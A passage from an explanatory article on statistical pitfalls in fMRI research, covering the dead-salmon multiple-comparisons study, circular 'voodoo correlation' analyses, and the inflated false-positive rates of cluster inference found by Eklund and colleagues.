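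They also thought that false positives were easier to correct than missed effects, because other laboratories will fail to repeat a false positive and a meta-analysis that pools many studies will dilute it. An effect that falls below the threshold never enters the published tables, so a meta-analysis cannot include it, even if the same weak effect was present in every study. They recommended an uncorrected cutoff of $p < 0.005$ with at least 10 adjoining voxels, which they estimated from simulations to be about as strict as a false discovery rate of 0.05.

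Bennett, Wolford and Miller's article appeared in the same issue, and one of its own simulations supports the worry about missed effects. They added a signal to the central 50 × 50 pixels of a 100 × 100 image of noise. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 detected 80 percent of the signal pixels, while Bonferroni correction detected 16 percent. Controlling the false discovery rate detected 54 percent, and 4.9 percent of the pixels it declared significant were false positives. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* (2022) also found that controlling the false discovery rate gave substantially more power than controlling the familywise rate.

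Bennett, Wolford and Miller asked researchers to report an error rate for the whole brain, but let them choose the level. Someone worried about missed effects could set the false discovery rate at 0.10 or higher, or publish the uncorrected map with the corrected voxels in another colour. Readers can't tell the error rate from a fixed rule such as "$p < 0.001$ and 10 voxels", because it changes with the number of voxels and the smoothness of the data. The calculated minimum cluster size for a familywise error rate of 5 percent was 10 voxels in one study and 81 in another. Bennett and colleagues' salmon paper cites a simulation in which Lieberman and Cunningham's combination, $p < 0.005$ with 10 voxels, produced clusters from pure noise almost every time.

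The two sides disagreed most about whether the literature corrects itself. Bennett, Wolford and Miller doubted it, because journals seldom publish failures to find an effect. For example, as a graduate student, Michael Miller scanned people recalling true and false memories and found two small active clusters. A rival team using a similar task found different ones. Colleagues told Miller to correct for multiple comparisons, none of his results remained significant, and the study was never published. The rival team published its uncorrected results. Later studies reported still other patterns, nearly all uncorrected and hard to replicate, while the literature gave the impression that researchers can use scans to tell true memories from false ones.

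Lieberman and Cunningham were right that strict correction can miss real effects. Their point about meta-analysis is also good, but it mostly supports releasing maps without a threshold, as Poldrack and colleagues had recommended in 2008. A meta-analysis could then pool the weak effects, and each paper could still report a known error rate.

Researchers also cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) to justify thresholds it had not recommended. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, examined 225 such articles from 2019 to 2022. Of these, 152 cited the paper to justify a statistical threshold, but only 30 used either of the two versions it recommended (a minimum cluster size of 10 or 20 voxels). None of the 108 articles that combined an uncorrected cutoff with a minimum cluster size matched the original simulation in threshold, voxel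 size and smoothing.

### One scan of one fish

The salmon study irritated some brain imaging researchers. *FMRI is Pseudo-science?*, a post from the Saygin Lab at the University of California, San Diego, suggests that the salmon team should have scanned "a red herring". It objects that no one publishes a single run from a single subject without any correction, and that the field knew about multiple comparisons long before the study.

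The objection to the design is fair. Bennett, Wolford and Miller themselves conceded that the salmon result applies only to the analysis of a single subject, and one scan can't show how often published findings are false. But a group study also runs one test per voxel, so it has the same multiple-comparisons problem, and 143 of the 490 papers from 2008 had not corrected for it.

The salmon analysis had a second flaw that could have added to the false positives. Noise in fMRI is correlated over time, so a voxel that is bright by chance in one recording is likely to be bright in the next. *Accurate autocorrelation modeling substantially improves fMRI reliability* explains that this can make inactive parts of the brain look active. A random rise lasting 10 seconds would cover a whole block of photographs, and an ordinary regression would treat it as four separate pieces of evidence. The common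 packages therefore estimate the correlation and remove it before testing, a step called pre-whitening.

Bennett and colleagues filtered out slow drifts but did not take this step. A dead fish has no heartbeat or breathing, two of the usual sources of correlated noise, but the scanner also produces it. This noise may partly explain why they found 16 significant voxels when chance predicted 8. The clumping of false positives could also explain it, and we can't tell these explanations apart from a single scan.

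It is also unclear whether the salmon's apparent brain activity would have survived a correction for whole clusters. Bennett and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for their 81-cubic-millimetre cluster but don't state whether it accounts for the rest of the search volume. The corrections that removed all the apparent activity applied to single voxels.

People outside the field often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI doesn't work. In *Brain Scans* (2014), the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic complained that it kept turning up in broad discussions of brain imaging's limits, when its authors had made a narrow technical point about statistical correction. Bennett told Live Science that the poster was meant for the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics. By the time the study won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012, its authors estimated that about 10 percent of papers still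 did so. They had also distinguished their point from circular analysis, in which researchers select voxels that show a strong effect and then use the same data to report how strong it is.

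## Why were the correlations between brain activity and personality too high to be true?

The salmon experiment raised the question of whether active voxels reflect any real activity. A second critique from 2009 concerned how strong the reported effects were. Brain imaging studies of emotion and personality often reported correlations above 0.8 between activity in some part of the brain and a person's score on a questionnaire. One was Eisenberger and colleagues' correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress in the Cyberball game. Another study found a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and how strongly one region at the back of the brain responded to angry speech.

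Vul and colleagues argued that correlations this high were implausible and that a common method of analysis had produced most of them. Their paper first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". A journal printed it under a milder title in May 2009, with several commentaries, including one by researchers whose work it criticised.

### How reliability limits a correlation

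Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If people fill in an anxiety questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, its reliability is the correlation between their two sets of scores. A reliability of 0.8 means 80 percent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. The rest is noise from things like a bad night's sleep or a careless answer.

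Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them, because it leaves their covariance unchanged on average but makes the standard deviations larger. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is therefore

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Vul and colleagues collected published reliabilities to put into this formula. The scales for the five main personality traits have reliabilities of 0.73 to 0.78. Some long, well-tested questionnaires are more reliable, but many imaging studies used short ones written for the study. They found less evidence about fMRI. Repeated scans of finger tapping had given reliabilities from 0 to 0.76. Reliabilities averaged 0.60 for a memory task and ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 for the amygdala's response to fearful faces.

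"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" puts reliability at 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI measures, and treats both as generous estimates. With those reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would produce an expected observed correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$, which the paper gives as 0.74. A perfect correlation is hard to believe, because a single brain region would have to account for the whole trait, and blood flow during one task would have to capture all of the region's relevant activity. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers should expect to observe about 0.37.

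A measured correlation can exceed the ceiling of 0.74 for two reasons. The reliability of fMRI depends partly on how long each person spends in the scanner, and can be well above 0.7, according to slides from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health. A small sample can also produce a correlation above the ceiling by luck. *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) concedes that the critics were wrong to call any particular value impossible. The ceiling is an average that researchers could expect under very favourable assumptions. A few higher values would have been unremarkable, but 78 of the correlations in the literature the critics examined exceeded it.

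### What 53 research teams had done

Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI papers using terms such as "jealousy", "altruism" and "grief", and found 55 articles that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The articles described their methods too briefly to show where the high values came from, so Vul and colleagues e-mailed the authors a short questionnaire. They asked whether the correlation came from a single voxel or the average of several, how the researchers had chosen those voxels, and whether they had used the same scans to choose the voxels and to compute the correlation.

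They obtained details for 53 of the articles. In 23 of these, the reported correlation came from one "peak" voxel, and in the other 30 it came from an average across voxels. Seven of the 30 had chosen their voxels by anatomy alone. In 28 of the 53 articles, the researchers had computed the correlation between brain activity and questionnaire scores at each voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same scans.

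In a circular analysis, researchers select data because they show an effect and then measure that effect in the same data. This is also known as double dipping, and Vul and colleagues called it the nonindependence error. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from circular analyses, which accounted for 66 of the 78 values above 0.74.

### High correlations from pure noise

Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments to show what this method can produce. Each had 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one personality score per person. All the numbers were random, so the true correlation was zero at every voxel. For each experiment, they correlated activity at each voxel with the personality scores, kept the voxels with a positive correlation significant at $p < 0.01$, averaged the activity in those voxels, and correlated that average with the same scores. The resulting correlations were very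 high.

It could hardly have been otherwise. A correlation and its t-statistic are two forms of the same result, and for $n$ people the conversion is

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

With 10 people, a voxel needs a $t$ of 2.90 to pass a one-sided cutoff of 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation ($r$) of about 0.72. About 100 of the 10,000 random voxels will pass by chance, all with correlations above that level. Averaging their activity raises the correlation further, because noise unrelated to the personality score tends to cancel out, leaving the part that happens to follow the score.

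The same calculation for larger studies shows how much depends on the number of people. These are the correlations that pass the cutoff of 0.01 when the data are pure noise:

| People in the study | Smallest correlation that passes | Average of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Many of the papers also printed a scatterplot of the selected voxels, with a dot for each person, to assure readers that one or two unusual people had not produced the correlation. But the selection favours voxels whose noise happens to fall along a line, so the dots line up whether or not there is a real relationship.

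Vul and colleagues repeated the exercise with data unrelated to the brain. They took temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, over 10 trading days in late 2008, and correlated them with the price movements of 3,315 stocks and other securities on the New York Stock Exchange. They kept the securities with the strongest correlations and averaged them, which gave a correlation of −0.87. The match was due to chance, so it would not help anyone predict prices on the eleventh day.

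Circular analysis can also create a false difference between groups. One of the surveyed studies asked men and women to imagine a partner's infidelity. The correlation between self-reported jealousy about emotional infidelity and activity in the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In part of the temporal lobe, the correlation was −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. The study reported the difference as significant at $p < 0.001$, and it looked as though men and women process jealousy in different parts of the brain.

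However, the researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it had the strongest correlation in men, and the temporal voxel because it had the strongest correlation in women. Searching the whole brain for the strongest correlation inflated the result for one sex in each region, while the measurement for the other sex was unbiased, so random numbers could have produced the same pattern.

### Whether an effect exists and how large it is

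People often confuse circular analysis with the error in the salmon study. Both arise because a scan contains so many voxels. A correction for multiple comparisons limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but it doesn't fix the exaggerated size of the effects that pass, and a stricter correction exaggerates them more.

Suppose a region has a modest true correlation with anxiety. Each voxel's measured correlation is the true value plus or minus some noise. The voxels that pass a high cutoff are mostly those where noise happened to add to the effect, so their average correlation is too high. Vul and colleagues demonstrated this by adding patches of signal of known strength to an image of random noise. As they raised the cutoff, fewer false patches passed, but the estimated strength of the real ones rose further above its true value.

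The correlation coefficient makes the confusion easy because researchers use it both to test for an effect and to measure its size. If a study of reading reports a $t$ of 13.2 with 12 people, few readers will take that as a measure of the effect's size. The equivalent $r$ is 0.97, which nearly everyone will read as an almost perfect relationship.

If the true correlation were 0.96, one region's response would account for 92 percent of the variation in proneness to anxiety, and doctors might use it for diagnosis. A correlation of 0.1 would account for only 1 percent. A correlation that weak could easily have nothing to do with how the brain produces anxiety, because anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, and both affect the BOLD signal.

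Vul and colleagues thought many of the inflated correlations probably reflected real but weaker relationships. They also suspected that a considerable number were entirely illusory, because some papers had misapplied the rules for correcting clusters.

### Measuring on fresh data

Researchers can avoid circular analysis by choosing voxels without using the correlation they plan to measure. One method is to define a region in advance. To study rejection, for example, a researcher could find the voxels in each person's anterior cingulate that were more active during exclusion than during inclusion, average their activity to get one number per person, and only then look at the distress ratings. Chance agreement between the ratings and the noise in particular voxels then cannot affect which voxels are chosen.

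This could miss a relationship in voxels that do not respond strongly to the task on average. A split-half analysis can find such a relationship. If each person had four scans with exclusion and four without, the researcher could use two of each to find the voxels that correlate best with distress, then measure the correlation in those voxels using the other four scans. The noise in the other four scans did not affect which voxels were chosen, so it is as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it.

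Splitting the data reduces statistical power less than one might expect. Each person's measurement becomes about 1.4 times noisier, but the number of people stays the same. The second half also involves only a single test, so it needs no correction for thousands of voxels.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers to reanalyse their stored data in these ways. By the time of their reply, Vul and colleagues had heard of one such reanalysis, by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, in which a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. Brain activity then accounted for 31 percent of the variation, down from 66 percent.

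Even 0.56 may be too high an estimate for people in general, because both halves of the data came from the same people. If the most anxious volunteers in a small sample happen to have unusually responsive brains in one spot, that pattern will appear in both halves. Splitting the scans removes the effect of chance errors in measurement, but not the effect of who happened to volunteer. Vul and colleagues accepted that a stricter test might have to hold out people instead of scans.

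*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* used held-back data to test a link between political views and the volume of a brain region, rather than its activity. The researchers first searched half of their data for such links and found, among others, that people with a smaller anterior cingulate tended to score higher on their measure of social ideology. They publicly registered that prediction before opening the second half. The link did not appear there or in an analysis of the whole dataset.

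### The defence of whole-brain analysis

Matthew Lieberman had co-written two of the papers that Vul and colleagues classed as circular. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that the critics had misunderstood the procedure. They argued that a whole-brain regression is a valid test, which checks for a correlation at every voxel, corrects for the number of tests, and reports where the correlation is significant. Researchers then print the correlation and a scatterplot to describe that result, and don't run a second test on the selected voxels. Lieberman and his colleagues also objected that the survey covered only how researchers had made their plots, so the answers could not show how they had drawn their conclusions.

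The statisticians Martin Lindquist and Andrew Gelman found this account of the method convincing. But their paper, *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, adds that although the test is sound, the correlation reported afterwards will be "radically inflated". Lieberman and colleagues accepted that the method is a poor way to estimate the size of a correlation, but said that estimating it had never been the purpose.

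Mbemba Jabbi, Christian Keysers, Tania Singer and Klaas Enno Stephan, whose own work was also on the list, went further and argued that correcting for multiple comparisons removes the distortion altogether. In a rejoinder excerpted on the blog The Neurocritic (2009), Vul and colleagues replied that their opponents had misunderstood what such a correction does. This was right, because the correction controls false alarms but doesn't stop selection from exaggerating the correlations that pass.

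Jabbi and colleagues also made a better argument, that the main question is often "whether and where in the brain such correlations may exist" and the strength of the correlations is secondary. If researchers had always treated the correlations that way, the inflation would have done little harm. So Vul and colleagues went back to the literature to see how researchers had used the reported strengths.

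A 2005 paper by Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one. It concluded that activity in the anterior cingulate accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies, against 16 percent for a personality questionnaire, and suggested that such measures of brain activity might explain far more of human behaviour than questionnaires can. A researcher on another surveyed study called its correlations "insanely strong" in a university press release. These statements seem to be about how strong the correlations were, not only where in the brain they were found.

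Lieberman also questioned the survey itself, telling the British Psychological Society that his team had found around 50 correlations in the surveyed papers that Vul and colleagues had left out, and that almost all of them worked against their case. Vul and colleagues acknowledged that the online draft had missed 54 correlations. They added 19 and left out the other 35, which came from an exploratory analysis in one paper that they considered irrelevant. The omission was embarrassing in a paper about selective reporting, but it didn't change the main result. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 were circular, and that count includes the disputed 35.

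Critics also complained that the simulation used only 10 people, while the surveyed studies averaged 18. With 18 people, noise alone rarely produces a correlation of 0.8. Vul and colleagues replied that the average was misleading, because the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16.

### How large was the exaggeration?

Lieberman and colleagues tried to estimate the inflation by comparing the average circular correlation with the average noncircular one, and found a modest gap. They thought part of the gap arose because the noncircular analyses covered a narrower range of brain activity, which lowers a correlation. Researchers often choose a region for these analyses because nearly everyone activates it during the task, and people may differ less from one another in such a region. Adjusting for this raised the noncircular correlations by about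 0.13, and Lieberman and colleagues suggested that the two groups of correlations might then be equally high.

Vul and colleagues could check the adjustment because some of the noncircular studies had chosen regions purely by anatomy, which should not narrow the range. The correlations in those studies were no higher, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.06, well below 0.13.

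The noncircular correlations are probably inflated too, which is a more basic problem with the comparison. They clustered around 0.6, but in studies this small, a correlation much below 0.5 would often not have been statistically significant, and journals seldom publish nonsignificant results.

In his commentary *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), Tal Yarkoni agreed that the published correlations were far too high but blamed small samples and strict cutoffs more than circular analysis. For example, a study of 20 people might measure ten regions, all chosen in advance by anatomy, as Vul and colleagues recommend, with a true correlation of 0.4 in each and a cutoff of $p < 0.005$. Each region would need an observed correlation of at least 0.6 to reach significance, and would have only a 13 percent chance of doing so. The significant correlations would average 0.69. If the study reported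 only those, readers would get an inflated figure even though nobody had selected any voxels.

In a sample of 20, a true correlation of 0.3 that passed the usual whole-brain cutoff of $p < 0.001$ would appear as 0.73 on average. If anxiety were weakly related to activity across half the brain, a small study would detect the relationship in only one or two spots and overestimate its strength there. Researchers might then conclude that they had found the brain's centre for anxiety.

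Yarkoni's best evidence was that large correlations disappeared in large studies. He knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8. One research group had studied 14 people and found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate during a memory task. When the group repeated the work with 53 people, the correlation was −0.28.

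Vul and colleagues confirmed the pattern in their own sample, where larger studies had smaller correlations whether or not the analysis was circular. They regarded it as a version of the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish their significant results and leave the others unpublished. Circular analysis involves a similar selection within a single study, because researchers report the voxels that passed the threshold and leave out the thousands that did not.

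In both accounts, the exaggeration comes from reporting only the results that pass a cutoff, and the two remedies deal with different parts of it. Independent data prevent the exaggeration that comes from selecting voxels within a study. A larger sample lowers the correlation needed for significance, so weak relationships can pass without being inflated as much by noise. Lindquist and Gelman proposed a third approach, a multilevel model that estimates the correlations for all the voxels together and pulls each one towards the overall average. It pulls the most uncertain ones furthest, so a very high value from a few people would shrink a lot.

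Later work with regions of interest suggests that the real relationships may be modest. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* compared brain activity during tests of empathy and of understanding other people's thoughts with questionnaire scores and task performance. Most of the correlations were not significant, and those that were ranged from 0.20 to 0.28.

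Some of the people who had taken different sides later wrote a paper together, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). Five researchers, including Vul and Poldrack, separately answered the same 14 questions and then listed what they agreed on. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, that slight distortions were common in the literature and severe errors less common, and that a claim about people in general requires independent groups of people. They still disagreed about whether papers should ever print circular estimates. Thomas Nichols was willing to allow them if they were clearly labelled, since a plot can reveal outliers, but Vul thought they could only mislead.

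### Circular analysis outside social neuroscience

Lieberman and colleagues also thought it unfair to single out research on emotion and personality. Vul and colleagues had written that they had no reason to think the problem was worse there than elsewhere, and another study soon showed how widespread it was. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42 percent. Another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on its circular result, and the distortion may be small.

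It can also be very large, as they showed with a pattern classifier. Volunteers had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to pick the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained the classifier on the odd-numbered scans and tested it on the even-numbered ones, so the training and test data looked separate. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent.

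When the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers, the accuracy was about the same. They had used the test scans to help choose the voxels, which favoured voxels whose noise happened to match across the training and test scans. Once they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, the circular analysis had made the effects of the judgement task and the kind of object look equally strong. With the corrected selection, accuracy for the judgement task fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 percent and remained significant.

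A second simulation involved a milder error. The researchers created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located it by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple comparisons, and then compared A with B in the same data. The first comparison tended to select voxels where noise had raised the response to A, so the second showed a false difference between A and B in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the expected 5.

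Psychologists encountered this problem long before brain scanners existed. In 1950 Edward Cureton built a test from the items that best predicted an outcome, then checked the test on the same people. The test appeared to predict the outcome well even though the outcome data were random, and Cureton called such results "Baloney!"

Circular analysis still occurs in other forms. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who record nerve cells before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then group the cells by their initial activity and find that the quiet cells became more active and the busy ones less so. But some cells were quiet or busy at the start only by chance, and those would have drifted back towards the average without any treatment. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses the term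 more broadly, for studies that present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that more than three thousand studies of brain networks did this over a decade.

In *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* (2011), Klaus Fiedler argued that all of psychology has the same weakness, because researchers choose their stimuli, tasks, measures and time intervals partly for the strong effects they produce. For example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people think the letter *k* is more common at the start of English words than in third place, although the opposite is true. Their explanation was that words are easier to recall by their first letter. When other researchers tested more letters, most did not produce the effect.

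Fiedler therefore doubted that splitting a sample solves much. Researchers can run pilot studies until they find materials that work and then report one successful main experiment. Using the first half of a sample to choose what to measure in the second half seemed little different to him.

This criticism of split-half analysis goes too far. The method gives an unbiased estimate for the voxels or materials the researchers chose, as long as they report it whatever the outcome. Fiedler's objection applies to how far that estimate generalizes beyond them. For example, testing new volunteers could show how strongly people misjudge the letter *k*, but no number of volunteers would reveal that most other letters give different results.

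## Why did the standard correction for clusters let through too many false positives?

Vul and colleagues were especially doubtful about the correlations in their survey because of one rule for correcting clusters. Many of the papers called a result significant if at least 10 adjoining voxels each passed an uncorrected cutoff of $p < 0.005$. Eisenberger and colleagues had followed this rule in the Cyberball study, and wrote that it kept each voxel's probability of a false positive below one in a million.

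Vul and colleagues checked the rule with AlphaSim, a program that fills a simulated scan with random noise, smooths it and counts the clusters. With the Cyberball study's settings, nearly every run contained a cluster of 10 voxels or more. The false positive rate per voxel was about 0.002, some two thousand times the stated figure. To keep the chance of any false cluster below 5 percent, the Cyberball study would have needed a minimum cluster size of 41 voxels.

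The one-in-a-million figure seems to come from a table in a 1995 paper by Forman and colleagues. That table gives error rates for a single slice with very little smoothing. In a whole scan, noisy voxels have many more neighbours to form clumps with, and heavier smoothing makes those clumps larger.

Lieberman and Cunningham had recommended the same combination based on a different simulation. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* that this simulation modelled one study of 32 people, with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 millimetres. Many laboratories resample their scans to 2-millimetre cubes, and ten of those cubes have only the volume of 1.3 simulated voxels.

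Researchers who distrust such rules can use software to calculate a minimum cluster size for their own scans. In 2016, a large test showed that these calculated minimums were often too lenient too.

### From voxels to clusters

Testing whole clusters is known as cluster inference. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains the reasoning: noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a cutoff than to push one. Real activity also tends to cover a patch of tissue, so a large patch of moderately active voxels can be good evidence even if none of its voxels would pass a strict test alone. The analysis has three steps:

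1. The researcher chooses a cluster-defining threshold, such as $p < 0.01$ or $p < 0.001$, and the software discards every voxel that fails it.
2. The software groups the remaining voxels into clusters of neighbours.
3. It compares the size of each cluster with the sizes that noise would produce, and keeps only clusters so large that noise would create one anywhere in the brain in fewer than 5 percent of studies.

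In principle, the familywise error rate should be 5 percent whichever cluster-defining threshold the researcher chooses. A lower threshold lets noise form bigger clusters, but the minimum cluster size should rise to compensate.

A significant cluster supports a weaker claim than a significant voxel. According to *Topological cluster statistic (TCS)*, researchers can conclude only that there is an effect in at least one of the cluster's voxels, but they can't tell which. This matters most at low thresholds, where a single cluster may spread over several anatomical regions.

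### How large a cluster can noise make?

The third step requires the distribution of cluster sizes expected by chance. SPM and FSL, two of the three most common software packages, derive it from random field theory, which Bennett and colleagues had used to correct single voxels in the salmon. The third package, AFNI, estimates it by simulating noise.

Suppose a map of z-scores covers a volume $V$, and its noise has a smoothness $W$, the width at half height of the equivalent smoothing curve. For a cutoff $u$, the expected number of clusters in pure noise is approximately

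$$m \approx 0.117 \times \frac{V}{W^3} \times (u^2 - 1)\, e^{-u^2/2}$$

If $p$ is the share of noise voxels that pass the cutoff, the volume above it should be $pV$ on average. The average cluster therefore has a volume of $c = pV/m$. Many clusters are smaller than this and a few are much larger. In three dimensions, the probability that a given cluster reaches a volume of at least $k$ is approximately

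$$P(\text{size} \ge k) \approx \exp\left[-\left(\frac{1.33\,k}{c}\right)^{2/3}\right]$$

and the probability that noise produces at least one cluster that large is

$$P(\text{any}) \approx 1 - e^{-m\,P(\text{size} \ge k)}$$

The software looks for the $k$ that makes this last probability 0.05. Here are the results for an invented search volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres and a smoothness of 10 millimetres:

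| | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clusters in pure noise | 52 | 13 |
| Average size | 290 mm³ | 118 mm³ |
| Smallest significant size | 3,970 mm³ | 1,150 mm³ |
| The same in 3-millimetre voxels | 147 | 43 |

At the lower threshold, a cluster has to be nearly 14 times the average size to count as significant. The calculation therefore depends on correctly estimating how often noise produces these rare, very large clusters.

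*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) lists two assumptions that cluster inference needs but single-voxel tests don't. The correlation between voxels must fall off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and the noise must be equally smooth everywhere in the brain, so that a single $W$ describes all of it. If one region is smoother than the rest, noise will form larger clusters there, and a minimum cluster size based on the average smoothness may be too small to exclude them.

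### Three million studies of people at rest

Earlier checks of these methods had mostly used simulated data, because scanning is expensive. By 2016, laboratories had put thousands of scans online. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) used resting scans of 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, none of whom had done a task in the scanner.

The researchers analysed the scans as if the people in them had been doing a task. They invented timings for it, such as 30 seconds of activity followed by 30 seconds of rest, or brief events a few seconds apart. Then they drew random groups of people and ran the usual group analysis, testing one group for activity or comparing two groups. Since the tasks were imaginary, they counted every significant result as a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of scans, timing, smoothing, group size and software,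 about 3 million analyses in all. If a method worked, about 5 percent of its analyses should have produced a false positive.

Single-voxel tests with a familywise correction kept the error rate within the intended 5 percent, and often below it, but cluster inference did not. At a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, its familywise error rate reached 50 percent or more in some settings, and 70 percent in the worst. At 0.001 the rate was much lower, though still usually above 5 percent. Cox and colleagues later summarised the published results and found that most tests had error rates of 15 to 40 percent at 0.01 and 5 to 15 percent at 0.001.

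The popular rule of $p < 0.001$ with at least 10 voxels had an error rate well over 50 percent, higher than any of the calculated corrections usually had.

FLAME1, an option in FSL, seemed to be an exception because its false positive rate often stayed below 5 percent. The 2015 paper traces this to the use of resting scans. FLAME1 estimates how much the true response varies between people, and this estimate can't be negative. The people in the resting scans weren't doing a task, so the true variation was zero and any error in the estimate made the test stricter. When the researchers compared random groups from a real task study, FLAME1 had the same false positive rate as FSL's ordinary method.

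The tests also uncovered a programming error that had gone unnoticed in AFNI for 15 years. AFNI's 3dClustSim program calculates minimum cluster sizes by generating random noise and smoothing it. At the edges of the simulated volume, it averaged in zeros from outside, which made the minimum sizes slightly too small. The AFNI team fixed the error in May 2015 after hearing from Eklund's group.

*Cluster failure* described AFNI's error rates as "particularly high" and partly blamed the bug. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, ran the test with the old and new versions of the program and found that the bug had raised the error rate by 3 to 5 percentage points at a threshold of 0.01 and by 1 to 2 points at 0.001. AFNI's results were also similar to those of the other two packages, which didn't have the bug, so most of the problem had to come from something all three shared.

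### Why distant voxels matter

All three packages assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels a distance $r$ apart is

$$f(r) = e^{-r^2/(2b^2)}$$

where $b$ sets the width of the curve. In real scans the correlation drops quickly at first and then declines much more slowly than this. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits better:

$$h(r) = a\,e^{-r^2/(2b^2)} + (1-a)\,e^{-r/c}$$

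Here $c$ is a second width, not the average cluster size from before. Suppose $b$ is 5 millimetres, $c$ is 10 millimetres and $a$ is 0.7. At a distance of 5 millimetres, both formulas give a correlation of 0.61. At 20 millimetres, the first gives 0.0003 and the second gives 0.04, more than a hundred times as much.

This long tail is a bigger problem at low thresholds because the clusters there are larger. The two curves nearly agree over the short distances within a small cluster. But in a cluster several centimetres across, voxels on opposite sides still share some noise, so they pass the threshold together more often than the software assumes. Noise therefore produces very large clusters more often than the formula predicts.

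Cox and colleagues calculated minimum cluster sizes from the scans of 198 people, once with the Gaussian curve and once with the long-tailed curve. At a threshold of 0.01, the long-tailed curve required much larger clusters, but at 0.001 the difference was far smaller. AFNI's 2017 course slides advise against using the Gaussian curve for fMRI at all.

Switching to the long-tailed curve lowered AFNI's error rates, but they stayed above 5 percent for imaginary tasks with long blocks. Part of the reason may be that slow fluctuations in the noise are spatially smoother than fast ones, so smoother noise affects studies that look for slow changes. The correction also still assumed that the noise was equally smooth across the brain. In the resting scans, smoothness varied, and false clusters tended to appear in particular places, most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of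 the brain towards the back.

### Shuffling the data

A permutation test needs neither assumption, because it builds the chance distribution from the scans themselves. Suppose a laboratory compares ten patients with ten healthy controls. If the two populations don't differ, the labels "patient" and "control" are interchangeable. The software shuffles the labels, computes a new map of t-statistics, applies the cluster-defining threshold and records the size of the largest cluster. It repeats this several thousand times to find how large the largest cluster tends to be by chance in these scans. A cluster in the real comparison is significant if it is larger than 95 percent of the recorded sizes.

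Shuffling moves whole brain maps between groups, so each map keeps its long-range correlations and its smoother and rougher regions. The clusters found after shuffling therefore come from the same kind of noise as the real data, whatever that noise looks like. In the 2016 test, the permutation method had the intended error rate in every comparison of two groups.

A test of a single group has no labels to shuffle, so for the sixteen finger-tapping volunteers, the software would instead reverse the sign of randomly chosen people's contrast maps. If tapping has no effect on the signal, and the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, a reversed map is as likely as the original. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to choose the signs. This version worked less well, and in some settings it found false clusters in up to 40 percent of analyses.

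Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, thought the fault lay in the test Eklund's group had used, which gave everyone in an analysis the same imaginary task timing. If the signal drifts the same way at the start of every scan, and the drift matches that timing, the whole group will show a consistent response. The data would then contain a real effect, though one unrelated to any task.

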